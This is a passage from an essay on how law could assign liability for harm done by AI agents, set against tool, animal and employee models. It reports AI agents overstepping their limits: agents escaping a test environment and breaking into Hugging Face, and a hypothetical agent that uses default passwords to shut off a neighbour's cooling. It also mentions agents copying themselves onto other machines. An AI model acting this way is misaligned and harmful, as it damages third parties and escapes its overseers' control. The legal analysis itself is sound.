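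The company asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the characters' output. In May 2025 Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in the conversations. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the supplier of a component. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeal court reviewed her reasoning.

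Conway's ruling is therefore an early-stage decision by a trial judge, and other judges may follow or ignore it. Her distinction between an app and its conversations might cause fewer problems for AI agents than for chatbots. Logging in with a default password expresses no idea, so a developer would struggle to defend it as speech. The Munich court took a different approach to free speech but was no more receptive to the argument. It gave Google's freedom of expression little weight because an algorithm produced the summary, which was mainly a commercial service and didn't reflect anybody's conviction as an opinion would.

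### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has also adopted the tool view. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, spoke about autonomous agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson objected to language that makes AI agents sound human, which he sees as a way for companies to avoid liability for what they caused. Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He wanted to rely on existing law before considering anything new.

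His remarks followed a summer of security incidents. In the most prominent, OpenAI's agents got out of a poorly sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, Ferguson suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests and the tests result in real hacks. On 30 September a senior FTC official described an industry-wide investigation covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The agency planned to demand information and compel testimony from executives, including those of METR, a research group that Anthropic and OpenAI had used to investigate incidents.

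The investigation is a change of direction for Ferguson. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that the law did not let the agency punish the maker of a general-purpose tool for possible misuse by others. By the end of 2025, the FTC under his leadership had cancelled the order. As recently as April 2026, he told lawmakers that the agency would use its existing powers against deception and fraud but should not oversee AI in general, according to *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026).

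These positions are consistent if whoever gives an instruction is liable for the result. Rytr's customers would have given the instruction to write a fake review, and the laboratories gave the instructions in their own tests. But this principle does not help much with the florist's case, because nobody gave a harmful instruction there. Ferguson's remark about tools fits a hammer, which does only what its user makes it do, whereas AI agents can also do things that nobody asked for.

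The FTC's own powers would not compensate the florist either. The agency can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, including breaking public promises about safety, but private victims cannot sue under the same statute. Criminal law has a different gap. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate subcommittee testimony by Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, who agreed that agents do not act independently of their creators but warned that American hacking laws were badly suited to them. The main federal hacking statute applies to a person who intentionally gains access to a computer. Neither the bakery nor the developer intended a break-in, so if the agent is treated as a tool, nobody had the intention the statute requires.

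Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and had misled people about safety. Because the lawsuit concerns the developer's own conduct, it could establish what reasonable care in testing involves, which none of the chatbot cases did.

### The tool view and the five tests

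The main strength of the tool view is that it stops businesses from blaming the machine. Schneier argues that without this rule, companies would have a reason to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with AI just to escape responsibility for mistakes. But the cases have not established a single rule for who pays or what standard of liability applies.

| Case | Who had to answer for the system | Proof of carelessness | Outcome |
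|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | The deployer | Required | C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees |
| Hamm clinic | The deployer, also for its contractor's work | Not required | Order to stop, appeal possible |
| Google in Munich | Google, as both developer and deployer | Not required | Order to stop, Google to appeal |
| Search summaries in Berlin | Nobody | Not relevant | Claims rejected |
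| *Garcia* | Undecided | Undecided | Settlement |

The first test is whether the rule reaches whoever can make the agent safer, and the result depends heavily on whom the victim sues. The victim usually knows the business whose website or agent did the damage, but that business may have bought the system from someone else. It can try to recover the money from its supplier only if their contract allows it, and a small business such as a bakery has little power to negotiate with an AI laboratory. Victims can sometimes sue the supplier directly. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that a company selling AI software to screen job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. The alleged agent was the software company, so the court did not have to treat the software itself as an agent.

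Results are equally mixed on the second test, whether the rule rewards care that a court cannot see. Like any negligence rule, the Air Canada decision fails to reward such care, and so do product claims about design and warnings. The German rulings apply whether or not a company was careless, so in theory they could reward all useful care. But a court orders the company to stop only after the harm, and fines it only if it repeats the conduct. A company that has never received a complaint therefore gains little under these rulings by improving its system.

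Negligence also does little to restrain deployments that do more harm than good, which is the third test. The Munich approach might restrain them more. Schneier thinks it could be devastating for Google's summaries, since tests found mistakes in about 10% of them and Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. He calculates that this makes 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That figure is too high because it assumes every search produces a summary, but the true number would still be large. Most of the errors harm nobody, and whether such pressure is desirable depends on how much the summaries are worth to their readers.

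The fourth test is whether a developer that looks for dangers ends up better off. A duty to warn makes a damaging test report even worse for the developer, because it then has to tell its customers. Even prompt repairs can count against a defendant. The Hamm court treated the clinic's quick correction of its chatbot as evidence that the clinic had been in control all along and could have prevented the error. American rules of evidence generally prevent victims from using a later repair to prove carelessness or a defect, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. However, a court may admit the repair to prove control if the defendant disputes having had it.

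On the fifth test, Air Canada and Google can pay, but the tool view does not ensure that other defendants can. It makes whoever used or made the system liable without requiring them to have insurance or a minimum level of assets. A court that treated the agent purely as the bakery's tool might order the bakery to pay the full $60,000, but the florist would recover only as much of it as a small bakery could pay.

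## What if an AI agent were treated as an animal?

Like a tool, an animal is property, but the law has never treated everything an animal does as its owner's act. A dog can bite a visitor while its owner is asleep, so judges needed rules for harm that no human chose. Their rules depend on the kind of animal and, for most kinds, on what its keeper knew. The keeper is the person who owns the animal or has charge of it.

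### Wild and domestic animals

In *Applebee v Percy* (1874), the English judge Brett distinguished between fierce kinds of animal and other kinds. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it injures anyone, whatever they knew about that particular tiger. If the animal belongs to a class that is not usually fierce, the victim must show that the owner had notice of its tendency to bite. A dog that growls, snaps or bares its teeth can put its owner on notice before it has bitten anyone, so the rule's common nickname, "one free bite", exaggerates a little.

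Mulheron (2016) explains in *Liability for animals* that both rules were based on the keeper's knowledge. The common law presumed that the keeper of a wild animal knew it was dangerous, and did not let the keeper prove otherwise. Someone harmed by a domestic animal had to prove that the keeper knew it tended to cause that kind of harm.

Courts classified animals by species, regardless of an individual animal's temperament. In *Behrens and Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957), someone brought a dog into a funfair booth although the circus prohibited dogs. The dog irritated a tame Burmese elephant, which knocked down the booth and injured a woman who worked there. The judge, Devlin, held the circus strictly liable (Casebriefs, *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus, Ltd*), even though the elephant was trained and another person had played a part in the accident.

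English law classed a camel at the zoo in London's Regent's Park as domestic, even though it classed a gentle elephant as wild. The camel crushed the hand of a visitor who was feeding it apples. According to Mulheron, the zoo called experts who testified that camels serve people as domestic animals and have no natural tendency to bite. The court agreed, and the visitor lost because the zoo did not know of any earlier bite.

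### Horses in England and a dog in New York

England replaced these rules with the Animals Act 1971, which kept the two categories. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its adults are likely to do severe damage. The keeper of such an animal is strictly liable. The keeper of any other animal is liable only if three conditions are met. First, the damage must be of a kind that the animal was likely to cause, or that was likely to be severe if the animal did cause it. Second, that likelihood must come from a characteristic that is unusual in the species, or usual only at particular times or in particular circumstances. Third, the keeper must have known of the characteristic.

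The House of Lords decided *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003) on the reference to particular circumstances. One night in August 1996, something frightened three horses in a field in Devon. They broke through two fences and ran more than a mile to a main road, where one hit Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. The trial judge found that the owners had not been careless about the fencing. The owners argued that their horses had no unusual characteristic, because horses normally bolt when badly frightened. The New Law Journal reports that the Lords held them liable by three votes to two. In the majority's view, a characteristic that horses show only when alarmed was enough.

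English keepers of ordinary animals therefore get much less than a free bite. *Welsh v Stokes and Another* (2007) went further and held that a keeper who knows how horses in general behave in certain circumstances can be liable without knowing anything more about the particular horse. The Court of Appeal's decision in *Ford v Seymour Williams* (2021) shows the limit of this rule. A horse reared because of a catastrophic internal injury, and the expert horsemen on both sides agreed that they had never known such an injury to make a horse rear. Forbes Solicitors' *Horse rider appeal dismissed* explains that the keeper was not liable, because even experienced riders did not commonly know of the danger.

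New York took a different approach in *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025). Rebecca Flanders, a postal worker, was delivering a package when the Goodfellows' dog slipped past its owner and bit her shoulder. Stephen Goodfellow testified that he had never seen the dog growl, but two other postal workers swore that it regularly snarled and slammed itself against the windows when they came to the house. The lower courts dismissed the case because nobody could show that the owners had been home on those occasions. New York's highest court reversed, holding that a jury could find that the owners should have known the dog was dangerous, which is enough for strict liability under New York law.

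The court also overruled *Bard v. Jahnke*, a 2006 decision that had barred people harmed by domestic animals from suing for negligence. In *Bard*, a breeding bull had attacked a carpenter whom nobody had warned about it. Victims in New York can now sue under strict liability if the owner knew or should have known of the animal's dangerous tendency, or for negligence if the owner failed to take reasonable care. New York had been an outlier, since some 36 states already allowed negligence claims by 2015. The court did not decide whether the Goodfellows had been careless.

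### From dogs to robots, cars and escaped agents

In *Robots as Animals* (2009), Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu used domestic animals as the legal model for robots that act partly on their own. Sophia Duffy and Jamie Patrick Hopkins compared self-driving cars with dogs in *Sit, Stay, Drive* (2013), and argued that a car's owner should be strictly liable for its accidents. Dog law supports this, because many American states have statutes that make owners pay for bites whether or not they knew the dog was dangerous. The owner of a self-driving car usually has insurance too, so the victim would be paid. But the owner cannot retrain the car, and making the owner pay improves the driving software only if buyers or their insurers can tell which cars are safer.

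In his 2016 post, Scherer suggested using both categories, treating risky systems such as autonomous weapons like wild animals, and systems that seem harmless or have a proven safety record like domestic ones. Using a safety record to classify a system departs from animal law, under which a circus elephant remains a wild animal however long it has behaved well. It may still be the better policy, since it would give developers a reason to build up such a record.

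Krook (2026) makes the most recent proposal in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. In one scenario, a user tells an AI agent to make a lot of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online for the physical work. The user intended no crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the people hired may not know what they are part of. Krook compares releasing such an agent to letting loose a wild animal, and suggests a new law based on the Animals Act, with the user as the keeper. An agent could count as dangerous if it had known criminal tendencies, lacked safeguards, or was an open model that nobody had tested by attacking it. A user who knew this and lost control of the agent would be responsible for what it did next, whatever they had intended.

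Krook's version merges the Act's two categories. It makes liability for a "dangerous species" depend on the keeper's knowledge and gives a dog known to have attacked people as an example. Under the Act, the keeper of a tiger is liable without any such knowledge, and a dog is not a dangerous species. This matters because, as Krook concedes, a user would not be liable if the agent had never behaved dangerously before. A law that copied the tiger rule correctly would not have this exception. The Act also deals only with compensation, and convicting users of crimes they did not intend is a much bigger step than making them pay for damage.

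The Act's provisions on escape are more useful than its categories. A keeper who loses an animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. Under the same rule, if an AI agent copied itself onto computers that its keeper did not control, the keeper would still be responsible for the copies. A person who takes in a stray animal only to prevent damage or return it does not become its keeper. A similar exception could protect a security researcher who captured a runaway agent in order to study or disable it.

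### What it costs to find out

The known-tendency rule gives a developer a reason not to test its agent. Suppose the developer counts as the keeper in the $10 million example, where $50,000 of testing cuts the expected harm from $200,000 to $100,000 by showing the developer what to fix.

A developer that doesn't test knows of no dangerous tendency, so it expects to pay nothing. If it spends $50,000 on testing and finds the danger, that knowledge makes it strictly liable for the harm that remains. Testing therefore raises the developer's expected cost to $150,000, even though it would save society $50,000.

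Lowering the price of the test would not solve the problem. Even if someone offered the developer the same findings for free, accepting them would raise its expected costs from zero to $100,000. Under the known-tendency rule, the developer would therefore pay up to $100,000 to avoid the findings, whereas it would have no reason to refuse them if there were no liability at all.

The protection ends with the first accident, because the developer then knows the agent is dangerous. At a 2% risk per deployment, that accident will come after about 50 deployments on average. From then on, the developer faces the full $200,000 in expected liability per deployment if it does nothing, so it tests. One uncompensated injury may be acceptable for the sake of a simple rule when a dog nips someone, but here the first victim bears a $10 million loss. The developer could also argue that its next model is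 a new animal with a clean record.

A "should have known" standard would not necessarily fix this. New York already had one for strict liability before 2025, and Judge Halligan, who wrote the *Flanders* opinion, found that it still gave owners "little reason" to learn what might make their animals dangerous. The evidence in dog cases helps explain why. The question was whether the Goodfellows must have noticed the barking and snarling in their own home, and nobody suggested they should have hired an expert to look for hidden aggression. If a court asked only what a developer must have noticed, a developer that ran no tests would have noticed very little.

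The standard works better if a court asks what a reasonable investigation would have found. A developer that skipped a test the court expected it to run would then face the same liability as one that knew what the test would have shown.

| Rule | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost if the developer tests and finds the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only if it knew | $0 | $150,000 |
| Liable if it knew or should have known, and the court expects the test | $200,000 | $150,000 |
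| Liable if it knew or should have known, but the court does not expect the test | $0 | $150,000 |
| Liable whatever it knew, as for a wild animal | $200,000 | $150,000 |

This solution therefore works only if the court knows which tests a careful developer would run, and it fails for searches that go beyond normal practice. Suppose the agent also has a more obscure flaw that adds $80,000 of expected harm. A further search would cost $20,000 and let the developer reduce that harm to $30,000, a net saving to society of $30,000. If no other developer runs such searches, a court is unlikely to require this one. The developer would then owe nothing for the flaw if it did not search, but would expect to spend $50,000 if it did, $20,000 on the search and $30,000 in damages.

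*Ford* suggests how an industry could benefit from shared ignorance. DWF's *Court of Appeal provides welcome confirmation on the Animals Act 1971* notes that a court may infer a keeper's knowledge from what horse owners generally know. Horse owners have learned about horses over thousands of years and have little to gain from keeping one another ignorant. What developers generally know about AI agents comes from only a few years of experience and depends on how much they choose to investigate and publish.

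Allowing negligence claims as well, as New York now does, helps in the same cases and has the same limit. The victim must still identify the test that the developer should have run. Mulheron finds that most negligence claims over animals in England fail. In a typical case, a runner in Leeds broke his ankle when a Great Dane weighing about 80 kg bounded into him. He lost because the dog had never done more than bark at people from a few metres away, so its owner had no reason to expect a collision. A judge who reasoned this way about an AI agent would in effect restore the free bite, by excusing the developer when the agent had given no earlier sign that it might cause that kind of harm.

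Only the wild-animal rule completely removes the advantage of not knowing about a flaw. The developer would pay for the obscure flaw whether or not it searched, $80,000 without the search and $50,000 with it. As critics of strict liability complain, the rule would also prevent some worthwhile deployments.

### Who decides which agents are wild?

Developers would fight hard over whether an agent counted as wild, because so much depends on the category. English courts had to decide about elephants and camels only once, and could then rely on the answer for generations. The Irish Law Reform Commission restated the two categories in a 1977 working paper, but Mulheron notes that the Commission doubted whether anyone knew the criterion behind them. An animal might count as wild because it is foreign, untamed or dangerous. A circus zebra, for example, is foreign but may be tame and harmless.

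The Animals Act is clearer, but it would give an odd result for software. Only a species that people do not commonly domesticate can be dangerous under the Act. If ordinary use counts as domestication, an AI agent that millions of businesses use would fall into the milder category however much damage it could do. Lord Nicholls, one of the judges in *Mirvahedy*, described a reason for treating common animals this way, which is that their ordinary risks are part of the "normal give and take of life". Neighbours who all keep dogs and horses expose each other to similar risks. The florist has no AI agent, and so bears the risk from the bakery's agent without exposing the bakery to a similar one.

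An agent's danger also depends on what its user connects it to. A model that can only read a calendar is fairly harmless, but the same model with a company's bank login is not. A court that classified the model alone would treat both uses alike, while one that classified each deployment would have to decide again in almost every case whether the agent was dangerous.

A legislature could decide in advance which AI agents count as dangerous. Britain's Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976 lists species, and Mulheron explains that anyone who keeps one needs a licence from the local authority and insurance against harm to others. A similar insurance requirement for AI agents would help when a deployer can't pay damages. But officials would have to update a list of AI agents every few months, far more often than a list of species. They would also have to define its entries by what an agent can do and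 has access to, because product names change too quickly.

### Does one copy's bite count against them all?

Suppose an AI agent at a hotel in Ohio breaks into a neighbour's system in March, and another copy does the same at the bakery in June. The known-tendency rule developed around individual animals and is hard to apply to groups. In *Draper v Hodder* (1972), a pack of seven Jack Russell terriers attacked a small child and bit him more than 100 times. The claim that their owner knew of a vicious tendency failed, partly because nobody could show which dogs had taken part. The child won in negligence instead. Mulheron explains that there was no evidence of a similar earlier attack by such terriers, but the owner knew that these dogs roamed and scavenged together and should have foreseen the danger of a pack.

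English and New York law would probably treat the two copies differently. Under *Welsh*, a keeper only needs to know how the species behaves, and copies of one model resemble each other far more closely than horses do. A keeper who knew about the hotel would therefore count as knowing about the bakery's agent. In New York, strict liability depends on what the owner knew about the particular animal. In *Bard*, the court refused to infer an owner's knowledge from the reputation of breeding bulls as a class, and since *Flanders* such evidence has belonged in a negligence claim. A New York court could reach the English result only by deciding that all the copies are legally one animal.

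Even if the incident counts as notice about every copy, a keeper has to have heard of it. The developer probably would, because customers complain to it and it may hold the logs. The bakery would not, unless the hotel or the developer made the incident public. An incident with one copy would therefore easily establish notice about the others only if the developer is a keeper. Krook expects the risks of AI agents to become common knowledge over time, which would put deployers on notice, but many of them would already have had their free bite.

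One copy's behaviour is only a limited guide to another's, because customers give their agents different instructions, tools and stored memories. A habit may appear at the hotel and never at the bakery. *Mirvahedy* offers a sensible way to handle this. If the model tends to try default passwords whenever a task is blocked, that is a characteristic that appears in particular circumstances, and a keeper who knows of it should expect it wherever those circumstances arise.

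### The keeper and the breeder

A breeder chooses a puppy's parents and handles it for its first weeks, but the owner then trains it, feeds it and decides whether to let it off the lead. There is therefore good reason for animal law to place liability mainly on the keeper. An AI agent's developer has more influence over it than the bakery that uses it. The developer trains the model, decides what it will refuse to do, and can often change or withdraw it after the sale, while the bakery writes a few sentences of instructions and chooses what to connect. A rule that made only the bakery liable would leave out the developer, which has the most power to make the agent safer.

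In the florist's case, if the bakery is the only keeper, nobody pays under the ordinary rule, because the developer's knowledge of the habit doesn't count. A warning to the bakery would have made it liable, so the rule gives deployers a reason not to read warnings.

The Animals Act may offer an answer, however, because it defines a keeper as anyone who owns the animal or has it in their possession, so an animal can have more than one. Many developers run their agents on computers that they own or rent and sell access by subscription. Such a developer is more like a stable that hires out horses, and remains their keeper while customers ride them, than a breeder who has sold a puppy. The Act also treats a keeper as knowing whatever an employee in charge of the animal knew about it. If the same applied to the testers who saw the agent try default passwords, the developer would owe the florist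 $60,000 even under the rule for ordinary animals.

Under that reading, a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download gives up possession of the copies, and the people who download them become their keepers. Developers could then escape this kind of liability by giving their models away, even though they cannot correct or recall a published model as they can a hosted one. A statute would need to prevent this, perhaps by treating the developer as a keeper of every copy whose dangerous habits came from the developer's training.

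Courts have other ways to hold the developer liable. The Irish commission observed that the general rules of tort apply to animals much as they do to other property, so a careless breeder is not immune from an ordinary negligence claim. Before *Flanders*, New York protected owners from negligence claims but refused to extend that protection to veterinary clinics, reasoning that clinics have expert knowledge of animal behaviour and are well placed to guard against it. This reasoning applies better to developers than to businesses, such as bakeries, that use their agents.

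### Lior's objection

Lior argues that the animal comparison only leads back to a human principal. If she is right, a court might as well apply the law of employers directly. In her view, the principal is best placed to prevent accidents, insure against them and decide how much to use the system, while victims can do very little because they cannot see how it works.

This correctly identifies who pays, but not under what conditions. The keepers of a dog and a tiger are both responsible for their animals, but the dog's keeper may owe nothing for a first attack, while the tiger's keeper is liable even then. Lior wants the human to pay without proof of fault, and a court could reach that result by classifying AI agents as wild animals. This would also avoid the frequent dispute over whether an employee's harmful act fell within the scope of employment, since the circus could not escape liability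 by showing that the elephant knocked down the booths outside its assigned work.

Her objection is stronger against the rule for domestic animals, which protects the keepers who know least. Animal law also has no rules, for any category of animal, about when a keeper must honour a promise. That is a gap in the comparison, because people give AI agents instructions in words and send them to negotiate and buy things.

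## What if an AI agent were treated as an employee?

A business tells an employee in words what it wants, leaves most of the details to the employee, and has the employee deal with strangers. It uses an AI agent in much the same way. If the law treated the agent as an employee, the business would be vicariously liable for the agent's wrongs under a rule that American lawyers call respondeat superior (Latin for "let the superior answer").

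### When an employer pays

*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) sets out three conditions for vicarious liability before applying them to machines. Someone must commit a tort, that person must be the defendant's employee, and the tort must fall within the scope of employment. The employer is then liable even if it was careful.

Most disputes are about whether the employee acted within the scope of employment. An employee who does the job in a forbidden way is usually still within that scope. But the employer is not liable if the employee goes off on what judges call "a frolic of his own".

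An American case about a drunken sailor shows how far the scope of employment can reach. The Coast Guard ship *Tamaroa* was being repaired in a floating drydock in Brooklyn. According to the appeal judge, Friendly, a seaman returning late from shore leave turned some wheels on the drydock wall. This opened valves that flooded tanks on one side, and the ship slid off its blocks and fell against the wall. The trial judge, Weinstein (1967), recorded in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States* that the drydock sank within the hour and that its owner claimed $750,000.

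The sailor did not benefit the Coast Guard by turning the wheels, and nobody could have foreseen that particular act, but the appeal court still held the government liable in 1968. Huberman explains that an enterprise has to pay for accidents that are characteristic of its activities, and drunk sailors crossing a drydock are a characteristic risk of running ships. If the same man had damaged something in the street on his way back, the government would not have been liable, because that would have been part of his private life.

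The court did not claim that its decision would prevent accidents. It thought that leaving the loss with the drydock's owner might do more for safety, because the owner could put locks on the valves. Similarly, in the florist's case, whoever runs the estate's cooling controls could have changed the factory-default password.

English courts have recently narrowed the scope of employers' liability. In 1990 an elder of a Jehovah's Witness congregation in Wales raped a woman who was a close friend of his family. Two lower courts held the organisation liable, partly because she would have ended the friendship if he had not been an elder. The Supreme Court reversed their decisions. According to Burrows (2023), in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB*, the wrong must be so closely connected with what the person was authorised to do that a court can fairly treat it as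 done in the course of the work. It is not enough that the wrong would never have happened without the job. CMS's *Supreme Court rules again on boundaries of vicarious liability* explains that the lower courts should have looked at the tasks the man was authorised to perform instead of his status as an elder.

Burrows also recounts a 2020 decision about the supermarket chain Morrisons. The company gave an internal auditor its payroll data to pass to outside auditors. He did so, but also put the data online because he resented the company for disciplining him. Morrisons was not liable to the staff whose details he published, because he was pursuing a vendetta rather than furthering its business.

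If a human employee of the bakery had turned off the florist's cooling, the bakery would probably have to pay in either country. The employee would have been doing an assigned job, cutting the site's electricity charges, in a wrongful way, and would not have been acting on a grudge.

### Contractors and careless hiring

A business is not normally liable for wrongs committed by an independent contractor. Barclays Bank used to send job applicants to a doctor, who examined them at his home and charged a fee for each report. Many of them later said that he had sexually assaulted them. Burrows explains that the Supreme Court held in 2020 that the bank was not vicariously liable, because the doctor was in business on his own account. Huberman lists factors that courts consider, including who controls the work, who supplies the equipment, and who takes the financial risk and the chance of profit.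 He also notes exceptions to the rule against liability for contractors, such as for especially dangerous work.

An AI agent takes no financial risk and earns no profit, so it is not in business on its own account, but its developer is. A developer that rents out agents supplies the computers, sets the price and serves thousands of other customers, much as the doctor had other patients. The bakery could therefore argue that it bought a service from a contractor, and that the agent was working for the developer. The argument is weaker if the bakery downloaded the model and ran it on its own machines.

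Employers can also be liable for their own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising someone. A company that gives a van to a driver without checking his record may have to pay, even if it treated him as a contractor. This is ordinary negligence, and Scherer's milder version of the employee model went no further in 2016. The florist would gain little from it. An employer can call a driver's last boss, but the bakery had nobody to ask about default passwords, because the developer had not shared its test results. The florist might do better by arguing that the bakery should not have left a new agent alone on the estate's network overnight.

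### The case for the model

Like Schneier, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis worries that companies could escape liability by replacing people with AI. To prevent this, he proposes in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that an algorithm be treated as a company's employee if the company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. The company would then be criminally and civilly liable for harm the algorithm causes, as it would be for harm caused by a human employee. His test resembles the one courts use to tell employees from contractors, and it would let victims and prosecutors use existing rules.

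*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, points to another benefit, which comes from how American juries divide fault. When a jury assigns part of the blame to an employee, the employer has to pay that share as well as its own. In one case the study cites, the jury assigned 19% to the employee and 45% to the employer, so the employer was responsible for 64%.

Suppose the jurors in the florist's case put 50% of the blame on the AI agent, 20% on the bakery and 30% on the developer. If nobody had to pay the agent's share, the florist would lose $30,000 of its $60,000. If the agent counted as the bakery's employee, the bakery would owe the agent's share as well as its own, a total of $42,000, and the developer would owe $18,000.

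Lior admits that there is something false about calling software a servant, but says that the strict liability that comes with the label matters more to her than the resemblance. Human agents have interests of their own, so the law requires them to be loyal. An AI agent, in her account, has only the purposes people give it, and the danger is that it may be too loyal and take bizarre or extreme measures to finish a task. The florist's loss is an accident of this kind.

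Huberman starts from fairness to the victim. A person who drives carelessly and hurts someone has to pay. If the same person sends a self-driving car instead and it makes the mistake, there may be no careless human to sue. Huberman doesn't think the rule for wild animals fits, because a self-driving car may well be safer than the driver it replaces. He proposes treating such machines as "pure legal agents", whose acts can make other people liable although the machines have no legal personality.

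A court using this theory would look only at the machine's outward behaviour. A self-driving car that ran a stop sign and hit a pedestrian would be negligent if a reasonable driver would have seen the sign, and no expert would have to explain the software. Huberman borrows an example from the legal scholar Ryan Abbott, in which a crane operator misjudges the spot and drops a steel frame on a passer-by. A court would decide whether the operator was careless. If a computer operating the crane makes the same mistake, current law treats the accident as a product defect, as if the crane had toppled over. Abbott thinks the computer's mistake is much more like the operator's.

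Lior and Huberman disagree about who should pay when the machine does nothing wrong. Suppose a child runs out in front of a self-driving car, too late for any driver to stop. Lior would still make the principal pay. Huberman objects that paying for every injury, regardless of how the machine behaved, would be absolute liability, which he considers foreign to tort law. His theory is much closer here to employment law, under which a driver's employer would owe the child nothing.

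### The missing wrong

The most serious difficulty with the comparison is that it requires the machine to have committed a wrong. Burrows explains that a vicariously liable employer has not broken any duty to the victim, but has to pay because the employee did. An American court made the same point in *Convit v. Wilson* (2009), which Lior quotes, when it said that the master's liability "is limited to that of the servant". If a driver has an unforeseeable heart attack and hits a wall, the driver did nothing wrong and the employer owes nothing.

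Legal duties bind persons, and an AI agent is not a person. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling AI systems to follow current law to telling cows to follow it. The florist's agent therefore had no duty to breach when it turned off the cooling, so the bakery and the developer have no breach to answer for. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the employer's rule does not apply to AI. *Operational Agency* (2026) traces the problem to tort law's assumption that harm is done either by a tool under somebody's control or by a person with its own legal status.

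In 1928 New York's highest court let a wife sue her husband's employer over his careless driving, even though she could not sue him. An employer can therefore owe money even when the victim has no claim against the employee, so the florist's inability to sue the agent does not by itself rule out a claim against the employer. But the case helps only a little, because the husband had a duty to drive carefully and broke it, and the law only prevented his wife from enforcing it against him. The case does not make an employer liable when the employee had no duty.

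O'Keefe would make AI agents "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily any rights. Breaking into the cooling controls would then be a real tort, and the ordinary rule would make the employer pay. Legal duties for agents would also allow laws written only for AI, such as a statute requiring agents to log every password they try. Asking whether a human in the agent's place had broken such a law would make no sense, because it wouldn't apply to humans.

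A legislature would almost certainly have to make this change, since it would create a new kind of legal subject. Duties influence people partly because breaking them costs money, and an AI agent has no money to lose. The agent's duty would mainly be a step towards making a company pay, and a legislature could make the company liable directly. O'Keefe also wants developers to build agents that refuse to break the law. The duties would define what the agents must refuse, but that benefit is separate from compensating the florist.

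The alternative is a legal fiction in which a court decides what a human who did the same thing would owe and makes the employer pay it. Huberman's theory works this way, and some recent bills also measure an AI system's conduct by a human standard. A judge could adopt the fiction without waiting for a legislature. It also gives a clear answer in the florist's case, because a human who logged in to a neighbour's controls and shut off the cooling would plainly be liable.

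The fiction becomes harder to apply as agents behave less like people. O'Keefe points out that they may copy themselves, deal with hundreds of people at once or erase their own memories. Suppose an agent is holding 300 conversations and sends one customer's confidential prices to another. No reasonable person would attempt that many at once, so a court would have to decide whether to compare the agent with a person handling only one. A human standard may also be too low. If an agent could easily have prevented an accident that no human could have, its employer would owe nothing, and such cases will become more common as AI improves.

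A related gap arises because many legal wrongs depend on what somebody intended or knew. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do. A person who deceives a customer commits fraud, but a company could say that its AI agent never meant to deceive anyone. Ayres and Balkin would use objective standards instead. A court could presume that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its acts, or it could require reasonable conduct regardless of intent. They argue that using an AI agent in place of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

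This removes the need to look for a state of mind, but someone still has to owe the duty. Ayres and Balkin place it on the people and companies that design and use the AI. Their approach is sound but incomplete, because when liability depends on whether a company took reasonable care, the florist must again prove what the developer should have done.

The fiction seems the best of these answers for a judge deciding the florist's claim, because it needs the smallest change in the law. The judge could add an objective standard wherever a wrong depends on intention. Real duties become more attractive once agents regularly do things that have no human equivalent.

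### Who is the employer?

A court that accepts the fiction that an AI agent is an employee must still decide who its employer is. Huberman leaves open whether it should be the user, whose work the agent does, or the designers, who built in its way of behaving. Holding the designers liable would depart less from existing product law. Lior would decide case by case, based on who was best able to monitor and guide the agent. In one of her examples, a security robot runs over a small child in a shopping mall's car park. The mall is a principal because it chose the route and could watch the robot. If the programmer knew of the fault and failed to update the software, the programmer is also a principal, because the mall could not have updated it.

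She expects the principals to be mostly developers in the early years, and operators later, as AI agents become widespread. That forecast has not held for agents sold by subscription. Many businesses now use them, but the developer still runs the model and decides when to change it.

Courts already have a rule for when one business lends an employee to another. In a case from the Liverpool docks, the harbour board hired out a crane and its driver to a firm loading a ship. The driver carelessly injured a man. The hire contract said that the driver was the hiring firm's servant, but the House of Lords held in 1946 that the board was still his employer, because the firm could tell him which cargo to move but not how to work the crane.

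The bakery was like the hiring firm. It told the agent to reduce the electricity charges, but the agent's tendency to try default passwords came from the developer. On this reasoning the developer is the employer. The manager who typed the instruction acted as a supervisor, and a supervisor does not employ the people he supervises, though he may be liable for his own carelessness. The Liverpool case also suggests that a developer could not avoid the florist's claim by writing in its terms of service that every agent works for the customer, because the florist never agreed to those terms.

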